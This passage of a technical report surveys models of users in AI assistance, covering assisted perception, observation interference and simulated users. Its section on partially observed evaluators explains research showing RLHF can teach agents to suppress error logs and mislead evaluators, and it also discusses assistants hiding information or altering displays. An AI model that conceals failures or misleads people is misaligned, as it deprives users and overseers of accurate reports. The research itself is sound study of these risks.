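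Users can often correct such guesses if they can see them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror that would display a model's profile of its user and let the user edit it. In one imagined case, the profile lists a chronic illness next to the evidence for it, which is a symptom the user mentioned once and never brought up again.

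## What the user perceives

A model of the user's observation function, $P_U(o_U \mid S)$, estimates what the user will see, hear or notice when the world is in a given state. In the kitchen, the assistant might estimate that the user reads the new label correctly 30% of the time and otherwise sees a smudge. It could then predict that the label alone will often fail to direct the user to the right-hand cupboard.

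Since the joint state $S$ includes the assistant, the function also covers what the user can see of the assistant. Gori and colleagues mention OctoPocus, a guide to gesture commands that shows users, mid-gesture, the probability the system assigns to each command.

### Perception, belief and the assistant's own view

The assistant also has an observation function, $P_A(o_A \mid S)$, which describes what its camera, microphone or keystroke log picks up. An eye tracker improves this function but doesn't change what the user can see. In the T-maze simulations, Zhu and colleagues let the assistant see the whole maze and every move the user made, but not the user's memory or beliefs. Designers who confuse the assistant's observation function with the user's end up assuming that the user has seen whatever the assistant can see.

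Beliefs are also separate from perception. Two people can read the same label, and one may not believe it because they remember that labels in this kitchen are often wrong. The observation function describes what each person reads, and the internal transition function describes how the reading changes their beliefs. Larger print can help someone who misread the label, but it won't make anyone trust it.

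Memory is harder to classify, because modellers can treat forgetting as either a change in the user's internal state or a failure to perceive it. Suppose the user watched someone move the tea three days ago. In the first case, the memory has a 10% chance of vanishing from the internal state each day, so it survives with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. In the second, the memory never vanishes, but the user perceives it imperfectly, and an attempt to recall it after $n$ days succeeds with probability $0.9^n$, which is also 73% after three days.

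The two versions make the same prediction for a single question, but different predictions if the assistant asks again a minute later. A user whose memory has vanished will fail again, whereas a user with an intact but faint memory has another 73% chance of success. A modeller could make the second version match the first by adding a variable that records the earlier failure, but that variable would be an internal state.

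People seem to lose some memories and temporarily fail to retrieve others, since a forgotten name can come back a minute later. Which kind of forgetting the assistant models matters when it changes the help it gives. Someone who has lost a memory needs to hear the fact again, while a hint may be enough for someone who can't quite retrieve it.

### Assistive state estimation

The side mirrors of some cars carry a warning that objects may be closer than they appear, so drivers have to correct every distance in their heads. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) proposed that an assistant make the correction by altering the image so that the user's usual interpretation of it is correct. This assistant changes the user's observations and leaves the actions to the user, whereas in 2018 the same three researchers had estimated users' mistaken beliefs about controls and changed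 the actions that the system carried out.

At each step the assistant forms its own belief $b_A$ about the state of the world. It then shows the user whichever observation $\tilde o_t$ should bring the user's belief closest to it:

$$\tilde o_t = \arg\min_{\tilde o} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(b_A(s_t)\,\|\,\hat b_U(s_t \mid \tilde o_{0:t-1}, \tilde o)\right).$$

The term $\hat b_U$ is the assistant's prediction of what the user would believe after seeing $\tilde o$ on top of everything shown before.

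Suppose a phone guides a blind user who could be in any of four rooms. The phone can name one object at a time, because a full list would be overwhelming. Three of the rooms, including the right one, contain a plant, and only the right one contains a computer. If the assistant is certain of the room, the divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the user assigns to the right room. Naming the plant raises $p$ from 1/4 to 1/3, for a divergence of 1.10. Naming the computer raises $p$ to 1, for a divergence of 0. But if the user doesn't know which room has the computer, $p$ stays at 1/4 and the divergence is 1.39. The plant is then the better choice, so the assistant has to know what this user can infer from each observation.

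Reddy and colleagues fit that knowledge in hindsight:

1. The user attempts a task, such as walking to some goal, while the system records what the user saw and did.
2. Afterwards the user states the goal, and the system computes a near-optimal policy $\pi$ for reaching it.
3. The system searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable, assuming that the user acted sensibly on whatever they believed:

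$$P_\theta(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}) = \sum_{s} \pi(a_t \mid s)\, b_\theta(s \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1}).$$

If the user turned left where the route goes right, the search favours values of $\theta$ under which the user would have thought they were at a different point, where left was correct. The parameters can be the probabilities in an observation function, or the weights of a neural network that estimates the state from observations. With a neural network, the model no longer separates perception from belief. During later tasks the assistant doesn't need to know the goal, because an accurate picture of the surroundings is useful for most goals.

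Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In the first two, the researchers specified the users' limitation in advance. One was to recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time. The assistant could see the whole digit and chose the rows, and participants recognised digits much sooner than when the rows appeared from top to bottom. Compared with rows in random order, the gain was small: 74.2% accuracy against 71.7%. (The paper labels the lower figure "unassisted", but the test it reports used the random order.)

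The other was a driving game whose picture froze for five of every ten time steps. The assistant received the same stale pictures as the driver, but it allowed for the delay better by predicting the car's current position and displaying a generated image of it. Scores rose (p < 0.001), and agreement with "I was able to keep the car on the road" increased from 1.67 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale.

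In the remaining two tasks, the system had to learn the limitation. Participants crossed a small grid using text messages that each named one object in front of them. Their maps left out 26 of the 78 objects. From participants' movements, the system correctly inferred that they were ignoring the unmapped objects, although it had to pool data across participants because each person's few attempts were too noisy. It then named only objects that were on the map and appeared in only one place, and participants reached their goals faster than without help (p < 0.01). A version that assumed they knew every object kept naming ones they couldn't place, and they rated its guidance no better than no guidance.

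In the last task, players flew Lunar Lander with the body of the craft nearly invisible, so they relied on a tilt indicator. The system learned that players underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the indicator's angle by an amount that varied by player. The lander's average tilt fell (p < 0.05). Players found it easier to tell when the lander was tilted, but not significantly easier to straighten it.

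In both tasks, participants used the fitted assistant last because it needed data from the earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the gain. Performance jumped when the assistant was introduced rather than rising gradually, which makes practice a less likely explanation. A bigger gap is that nobody measured what the participants believed. An exaggerated indicator could make players react sooner without making their beliefs about the tilt more accurate.

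Reddy and colleagues could check the user's beliefs only in simulation. Their simulated user walked through a scanned house, and the assistant had an exact model of how that user formed beliefs. The user reached the goal in every trial, up from 73%, and took 39 steps instead of 71. The typical probability the user gave to its true position rose from about 18% to 49%.

### What users infer from the assistant's choices

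*Assisted Perception* assumes the user accepts each observation as given. Later work pays more attention to what users can do with what they are shown. Zhu and colleagues, who study assistants that propose design changes, argue that a user's answer depends on what the user can reliably evaluate from the current state, and that the assistant should infer this and plan with it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which concerns alerts in a time-critical task, points out that earlier user modelling leaves out what users can infer without being told.

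What an observation means to the user depends on the assistant's policy, and silence is the simplest example. Suppose the kitchen assistant speaks up 90% of the time when the tea has moved and never when it hasn't, and the user thinks there is a 30% chance that it has moved. A user who knows this policy should lower that estimate to about 4% if the assistant stays silent.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

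*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies assistance games in which the user and the assistant may each see only part of the state. It examines whether an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants, but doesn't know at first what that is, would ever keep information from the user.

Under their definition, an action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action, with the same effect on the task and the same immediate reward, that gave the user a strictly more informative signal. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone holding the second could produce the first without knowing the state, for instance by deleting lines from a list. Withholding a warning because there is no time to give it doesn't count as interference, since giving it would have affected the task.

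Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no information that the user lacks, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions. The idea of the proof is that a user who receives the fuller signal can always ignore part of it, and so cannot do worse.

An assistant with private information may need to interfere with what the user observes. In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones are compatible but can only remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who sees the full list picks the right one 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the user always picks the right one. Every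 optimal pair of policies in this game uses interfering actions, and the user can choose from the list without inferring anything from the removals.

This only appears to contradict the classic theorem that more information never hurts a single decision-maker. A user who knows the assistant's rule learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and the full list doesn't contain that information. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition of interference that compares whole policies instead of single actions. Under it, the filtering is not interference, and they prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere.

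The assistant also has no need to hide versions if it can tell the user which ones are compatible. That result assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the user understands them. Real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to hide versions to persist in practice.

An assistant may also alter information to find out what the user wants. For example, a user might be choosing between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors, and slightly prefer one brand. Later the assistant will have to choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. The later choice matters far more to the user, but the assistant doesn't know which machine they prefer. It can disguise the present choice as the later one and watch what the user picks. In the paper, the present choice is worth 1 point and the later one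 10. If the assistant starts with no idea of the preference, it gets 1 point now and 5 on average later by being honest, compared with half a point now and 10 later by disguising the choice. The incentive disappears if both sides can talk freely, or if the user deliberately signals the preference through the first choice, though few people would think of the convention this requires.

The third reason is that users make mistakes. Here a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary tells the user only which setting is better, so that its expected value is 4. The user is noisily rational and picks an option worth $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{x}$. The expected results are

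$$\text{manual: } \tfrac12\cdot\frac{7e^{7}}{e^{7}+1}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.86, \qquad \text{summary: } \frac{4e^{4}}{e^{4}+1}\approx 3.93.$$

The manual gives worse results because a user who learns that the settings differ by only 1 point picks the worse one 27% of the time. When the difference appears to be 4 points, the error rate is under 2%. The gain is small and depends on this model of error. Users who choose almost at random do better with the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, which is plausible, but the calculation doesn't test this because the simulated user reads both texts perfectly.

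In another simulation, a user chose among five products, and only the assistant could see some of their qualities. Hiding products never helped when the assistant had no private information. The more private information it had, the more products it was useful to hide. Hiding too many also removed options the user had good reason to want.

### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

So far, the assistant has been scored on what really happens to the user. Many systems learn instead from people's judgments of results they have only partly seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If the model is an agent that browses the web or runs commands, much of its work is hidden from them.

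Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees observations $\vec o$ in place of the full course of events. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened and prefers $\vec o$ to $\vec o\,'$ with probability

$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o\,') = \sigma\left(\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid \vec o] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid \vec o\,']\right)\right).$$

$G$ is the true value of the events, $\beta$ sets how consistently the evaluator prefers the better-looking option, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference into a probability. Standard RLHF does not account for the gap between events and observations, so it trains the model to produce results that look good.

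"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives the example of an agent that has to install CUDA and can suppress error messages. A visible failure scores $-5$. A hidden failure scores $-(5 + r)$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried, which scores 0. With $r = 1$, an evaluator who finds both equally likely gives that log an expected score of $-3$, which is better than the $-5$ for an honest error message, so training teaches the agent to suppress errors. Training avoids this only if evaluators who see such a log believe the probability of a hidden failure is above $5/(5+r)$, or about 83% when $r = 1$.

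Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation leaves no trace in a short log, and the evaluator tends to assume that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long log showing that it succeeded, even though the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and call the suppressed errors deceptive inflation. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't optimal must show at least one of the two, compared with an optimal policy that looks worse.

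The proposed correction is to model the evaluator's beliefs. If the designers know $B$, they can look for values $G$ that explain the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

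In the fourth setting, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback lacked the information needed to stop it. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can learn only the average value of those two cases from an evaluator's choices. Two sets of values produce identical feedback if their differences cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Without this ambiguity, small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in $G$. But $B$ differs from person to person, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them, or adding some evaluations in which the evaluator sees everything, though these take more resources.

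Emmons and colleagues cite later experiments by Wen et al. and Williams et al. (both 2024), in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. They also show that the incentive changes when the user has to act on the result. In their example, an installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 point if the installation worked and $-2$ if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation and gets half a point on average. An assistant that shares this score therefore turns on logging, including of errors.

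### Manipulation and the accuracy test

Propaganda also works by choosing what people see in order to change what they believe. The user of an altered display cannot see the original, did not choose the alteration, and may act on it without having weighed it. Reddy and colleagues describe their method as a way to "trick" people (their quotation marks) into the correct estimate. On this view, the lander's tilt indicator is deceptive even if it helps the user land well.

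A defender can reply that every display selects and distorts. Road maps show roads far wider than they are, because at true scale they would be too thin to see. On this view, a display should be judged by whether it makes the user's beliefs more accurate. Lang and colleagues use the same test, calling behaviour misleading if it increases an evaluator's error and informing if it reduces it. The test catches misleading behaviour that a ban on false statements would allow. For example, an assistant can mislead by truthfully listing every fault of one product and none of its rival's.

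The accuracy test is more convincing if it also covers what users believe about the display. In the driving game, participants judged the car's position better with the generated pictures, but their agreement that they could tell the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25. Being less aware of the delay is harmless when the predictions are right, but a driver who mistakes a wrong prediction for a live picture has no reason to doubt it. The method does not protect against this because it treats the assistant's belief as the truth.

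The test can show whether an assistant misleads the user, but someone still has to judge whether it helps. The disguised choice of computers fails the test but benefits the user, while the overlong log passes and leaves the user worse off.

Telling the user how the assistant interferes answers much of the objection. Emmons and colleagues show that a user who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even while the assistant interferes, meaning that things the user considers 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. They therefore call this interference rather than deception. They suggest that future systems could show when they interfere and let users override it. In the lander example, the display might mark the angle indicator as altered and include a switch that shows the true angle.

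However, a player who knows that the indicator exaggerates may start to correct for it, and the system would then have to refit its model of that player. Reddy and colleagues assume that users don't adapt this way, but they report that performance tended to improve when users did.

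## How the user acts

A policy model predicts the user's next action by estimating $\pi_U(a_U \mid s'_U, o_U)$, the user's policy in the model of Gori and colleagues. In the kitchen, the assistant might estimate that a user who knows the tea has moved will still open the left cupboard out of habit one morning in ten.

An assistant can use such a model to plan, by simulating how the user would respond to each thing it might do. It can also use Bayes' rule to infer the user's aim from an action they take. Both uses depend on how well the model captures the user's mistakes. Designers have tried approaches ranging from a single error rate to a language model that simulates the user.

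### A rule with an error rate

The simplest policy model is a rule plus a chance of breaking it. Gori and colleagues use one for a person who moves a cursor along a line by pressing left or right. If the target is at $G$ and the cursor at $P$, the user presses towards the target most of the time:

$$\pi_U(a_U \mid G, P) = \begin{cases} 1 - e & \text{if } a_U \text{ points from } P \text{ towards } G,\\ e & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

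The error rate $e$ covers every reason for pressing the wrong key, from a tremor to a moment's inattention.

Suppose four targets lie in a row, all equally likely, and the cursor starts between the second and third. The user presses right. If $e = 0.1$, the probability of this press is 0.9 if the user's target is on the right and 0.1 if it is on the left, which gives the second row of the table below. The assistant then moves the cursor between the third and fourth targets, and the user presses left.

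| Assistant's belief | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After "right", assuming $e = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After "right" then "left", assuming $e = 0.1$ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| After "right", assuming $e = 0.01$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| After "right" then "left", assuming $e = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

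Suppose the user wanted target 2 and the first press was a slip. The second press was correct, since target 2 is also to the left of the cursor. Both versions of the assistant give target 3 the highest probability. If the assistant selects a target once its probability reaches 95%, the version that assumes $e = 0.01$ wrongly selects target 3, while the other version waits for another press. If the real error rate is 10%, the user wants target 3 in only 75% of the cases where these two presses occur. The version that assumes $e = 0.01$ is then wrong in one case out of four, although it calculates that it will be wrong in about one out of 34.

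A slip does lasting damage only if the assistant acts too soon instead of asking for another press. With the cursor back between targets 2 and 3, one correct press to the left cancels the slip under either assumption and leaves the first three targets equally likely.

The assistant in this example moved the cursor because a press in the new position would tell it more. BIGPoint, the pointing technique that Gori and colleagues describe, chooses each cursor position this way. Its criterion is the expected information gain,

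$$\text{gain}(P) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_{a_U}\left[H(b \mid a_U, P)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the assistant's belief $b$ about the target, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely targets have an entropy of 2 bits. With $e = 0.1$, the first press should remove 0.53 bits. After that press, another one from the same position would remove only 0.21 bits, while a press from between targets 3 and 4 would remove 0.53. An assistant that assumes $e = 0.01$ expects 0.92 bits from the first press, so it overrates what each answer is worth.

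The designers use information gain as a stand-in for their real aim, reaching the target in as few presses as possible. Users may also find it hard to anticipate a cursor that moves according to the assistant's beliefs. Gori and colleagues point out that people quickly get used to the fixed mapping from hand movement to cursor movement in most operating systems.

### Noisily rational users

A fixed error rate treats all mistakes as equally likely, whether they cost a second or a broken cup. The noisily rational user, whom Reddy and colleagues assumed when they estimated mistaken beliefs about controls, makes costly mistakes less often. The general formula adds a parameter $\beta$:

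$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, $Q(s,a)$ is again the action's value to the user, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the user chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the user comes closer to always choosing the best action. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions whose values differ by 2.2, the user picks the worse one 10% of the time. Halving the difference to 1.1 raises the error rate to 25%, and doubling it to 4.4 lowers the rate to 1.2%.

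The formula is common in work on assistance partly because it is easy to use, but it has some odd consequences. If a user is indifferent between two cupboards, the formula gives each a probability of one half. But if the designer lists "open the left one with the left hand" and "open the left one with the right hand" as separate actions, the left cupboard's probability rises to two thirds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) avoid this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by counting actions with equivalent effects as one.

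A more serious problem is that people's mistakes follow patterns. Someone who habitually opens the left cupboard keeps making the same mistake, even when the consequences are serious. The formula can reproduce this only if the designer builds the habit into $Q$, for instance by treating it as saving effort.

### Imitation and planning in Minecraft

Designers can also copy what people do. In behaviour cloning, they record people at work and train a neural network to predict each action from the situation, without assuming that the action was sensible. In planning-based simulation, they instead give a simulated user a goal, and an algorithm finds good ways to reach it.

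*AssistanceZero* compares both approaches in a building game based on Minecraft. Only the user sees a translucent blueprint of the house. Both the user and the assistant can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and place or break blocks. They share a score that rises by one for each correct block action and falls by one for each incorrect one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

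The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then built eight models of the human player. Two were planners, trained by trial and error with the algorithms PPO and AlphaZero. Three were imitation models, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three were hybrids built with piKL, a method that searches ahead for rewarding actions but starts from an imitation model's predictions, so it favours moves a person might make.

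The table shows both planners and, for the other two types, the versions trained on all the recordings. Lower cross entropy is better, because it means the model gave more probability to what people did.

| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House built after 5 min | House built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO planner | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
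| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Hybrid (piKL) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 10, assuming natural logarithms. The PPO planner, which approximates a noisily rational user, therefore predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing would, because it gave high probability to efficient moves that people didn't make.

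The imitation models predicted single actions best but built more slowly than people. A small error puts the simulated builder in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. The hybrids predicted almost as well and built at about the human pace, partly because the researchers considered that pace when choosing how far the search could depart from imitation. With more freedom to search, the simulated builder outpaced people for the first ten minutes and predicted their actions less well.

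Memory also improved prediction. Removing the best imitation model's memory of earlier steps raised its cross entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. The history of play may reveal the player's skill, so a policy model with memory can capture part of the user's internal state without a separate variable for it.

### Training an assistant on a simulated person

The algorithm that gives *AssistanceZero* its name keeps predicting separate from acting:

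1. A neural network reads the history of play and predicts which block belongs at each position and what the user will do next.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of assistant actions and user responses, and scores them against the predicted house.
3. The assistant takes an action that the search favours, and the network learns from what follows.

PPO had to learn both tasks at once from a noisy score. It mostly learned to build little or nothing, because early guesses about where blocks belong usually lose points.

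The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with hybrids generally did best, and those trained with planners did worst. When paired with the hybrid in the table, the assistant they kept built 26% of the house and reduced that simulated user's block actions from 245 to 179.

Sixteen people then built houses in four conditions: alone, with the *AssistanceZero* assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with *AssistanceZero* than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, *AssistanceZero* broke others that were wrong in the same way.

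This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people. The evidence that a more realistic human model produces a better assistant is weaker, because no participant tried an assistant trained with a planner. That comparison relies on the eight simulated users, and six of them came from the same 18 recorded sessions.

### Language models as simulated users

Recording people is slow, so developers often prompt a language model to play the user. The assistant under test then talks to this simulated user, sometimes thousands of times. A common setting is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent handles requests such as returns and exchanges.

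Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models behaved more uniformly, gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites other studies in which simulated searchers and pupils knew more than their roles allowed.

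Part of this cooperation comes from the design. The τ-bench customer follows an assigned instruction and ends the conversation only when it has met its goal, so it cannot decide against a purchase, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out. Paid participants who act out the same instructions can't really decide against one either. A simulator could therefore match these participants in every respect and still be wrong about which real customers buy.

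The choice of simulator also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), simulated users made the agent appear worse at hard tasks and better at moderately difficult ones than real people did. Developers therefore cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

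*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. Real users phrase requests carelessly and add details as they go, while a model trained to be helpful tends to write complete, tidy requests. The researchers therefore trained models to produce the user's side of conversations. When these models played the user in coding and maths conversations, the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The new models also resembled people more closely in separate tests, which matters because a lower score alone doesn't show that a simulation is realistic.

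The gap between simulated and real users is smaller when the user has little to do. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent that moves objects could ask which object the user meant. It succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks with Google's Gemini as the user and in 27 with a person, although Gemini's answers averaged 30 words and the person's averaged 4. The extra failures with the person came mostly from answers too short to identify the object.

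Tests of how realistic simulated users are also have gaps. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that researchers often judge simulated users against other language models instead of people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether existing evaluations could detect faults planted in simulated users. All four sets of tests failed to detect a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

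### Simulated users with a chosen character

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated customer. A common method is to have a language model label the user in each of a set of complete real conversations, then train a simulator to write that user's messages given the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the label contains information about later parts of the conversation. A customer labelled "frustrated" may have become so because the old assistant gave poor answers, and a simulator given this label will write angry messages even if a new assistant answers perfectly.

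Their example is a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half of the time, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "bought". A new assistant that always recommends item 1 would sell to 80% of real customers. The simulation misses this improvement and shows sales to only 50%, because the simulator first draws the label at the old rate and then writes a conversation to fit it.

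Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes. Developers can restrict labels to facts that hold before the conversation starts, such as low patience. They can also give the simulator a description of the assistant it is talking to. Or, at each turn, the simulator can generate the user's current mood and intentions using only what has happened so far, and then write the message. In this report's terms, the last change adds an internal state to the policy model.

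The test of these changes used conversations about buying shoes, with assistants whose styles were not in the simulator's training data. With a very terse assistant, real users averaged 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator averaged 25.4, and a simulator that combined turn-by-turn states with a description of the assistant averaged 11.8.

The improvement was less complete in general chatbot conversations. The turn-by-turn simulator brought the average length down from the standard simulator's 7.4 turns to 4.8, close to the 4.3 turns real users took. But it barely changed how the simulated users pursued their aims. They refined their requests step by step 30% of the time, compared with 29% for the standard simulator and 48% for real users.

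Another problem with simulators that work only from prompts was that they matched their assigned profiles, which covered traits such as computer literacy, more closely than the real people behind those profiles did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulators scored 0.90 and the people scored 0.72.

### When the user can refuse advice

A user's policy also depends on what the assistant does. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study assistants that can only make suggestions. If the user accepts with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows their own policy, their behaviour is a mixture:

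$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\, \pi_{\text{sug}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \alpha)\, \pi_U(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{sug}}$ is the assistant's policy for making suggestions. In the general version, $\alpha$ can depend on the history of the interaction.

The best plan for the task can be bad advice. Suppose a user chooses between left, which ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and right, which leads to a second choice. There, right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user who goes left at the start gets 0.5, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. An assistant that knows the task suggests right both times. The user's expected reward becomes

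$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5}_{\text{ignores the first suggestion}} + \underbrace{\alpha \cdot \alpha}_{\text{accepts it}}.$$

After accepting the first suggestion, the user reaches a choice whose expected value is only $\alpha$, because they may ignore the second suggestion. The total expected value is 0.44 if $\alpha = 0.25$, which is worse than no help, and 0.74 if $\alpha = 0.8$. The advice helps only if the user accepts it more than half the time. Below that, the assistant should suggest the safe option.

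The assistant can find good advice in general by treating acceptance as part of the environment, so that a suggestion leads to the suggested action with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the user's own choice. Dieckow and Murena prove that the best suggestions in this modified problem never leave the user worse off than they would be without help, as long as the assistant knows $\alpha$ and the user's policy. If it doesn't, it can estimate both during use.

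In the simulations of a user walking across a grid, the assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. When each suggestion made the user less willing to accept the next, an assistant that could stay silent saved its suggestions for the situations that mattered most. The kitchen assistant might likewise do well to keep quiet about a teaspoon so that the user still listens when it mentions the tea. But no people took part in these tests, and real users may refuse advice for reasons that a single probability doesn't capture.

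### Users who act to teach

People also adjust their actions to what the assistant will make of them. The word-guessing study with ten participants that Çelikok and colleagues described rests on a model from Peltola, Celikok and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*. Passive users take each question at face value, while steering users, who plan ahead, give answer $a$ with probability

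$$P(a \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \bar{x}_a},$$

where $w$ describes the user's interests and $\bar{x}_a$ is the average description of the words likely to come up after answer $a$. The relevance of the current word drops out of this formula. If the target is "guitar" and the system asks about "furniture", a steering user might say yes because they expect "piano" to come next.

In simulations, users who steered the system got the best results when it assumed they would do so. That system performed markedly worse with passive users because it interpreted their plain answers as strategic. Peltola and colleagues therefore combined the steering and passive user models and let the system learn how much weight to give each. The combined version performed nearly as well as the correct model for both kinds of user, and they tested this version with the ten participants.

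Peltola and colleagues had collected those participants' relevance judgments before the game. The system did worse when they gave it these judgments instead of the live answers, which suggests that people did change their answers as they played. The researchers caution that they can't tell whether participants accurately understood how the system worked.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show what an assistant can lose by assuming that users never teach. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side, and the robot must add the last block.

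A person who wants A and ignores the robot always places a block at the side, while one who wants B does so half of the time. If the robot gave A a probability $b$ beforehand, its new estimate is

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12 (1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top wouldn't help the person either, because a block there fits only B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B on its next move. Assuming a more rational user doesn't change this, because the estimate already assumes perfect choices.

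A robot reasons differently if it expects the user to teach it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear with no extra effort by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has a signal that takes no extra effort, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy.

The result assumes a perfectly rational user. In the model, the user chooses a signal by imagining how a robot that doesn't expect teaching would respond. If $b$ is low and that imagined robot nearly always picks what seems best to it, the benefit of signalling shrinks exponentially, and a noisily rational user would hardly notice it. Half the time, a user who wants B but isn't trying to teach will place a block at the side, and the robot will then build A.

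Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects to be taught is more responsive to the person, however accurate that assumption is, so the person has more control over the outcome. This is an advantage for someone who knows the convention or can learn it. They tested the idea only in calculations on this small example, so we don't know how quickly people would learn the convention. For first-time users, the mixture from Peltola and colleagues looks safer.

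### Predicting an action without knowing whether to help with it

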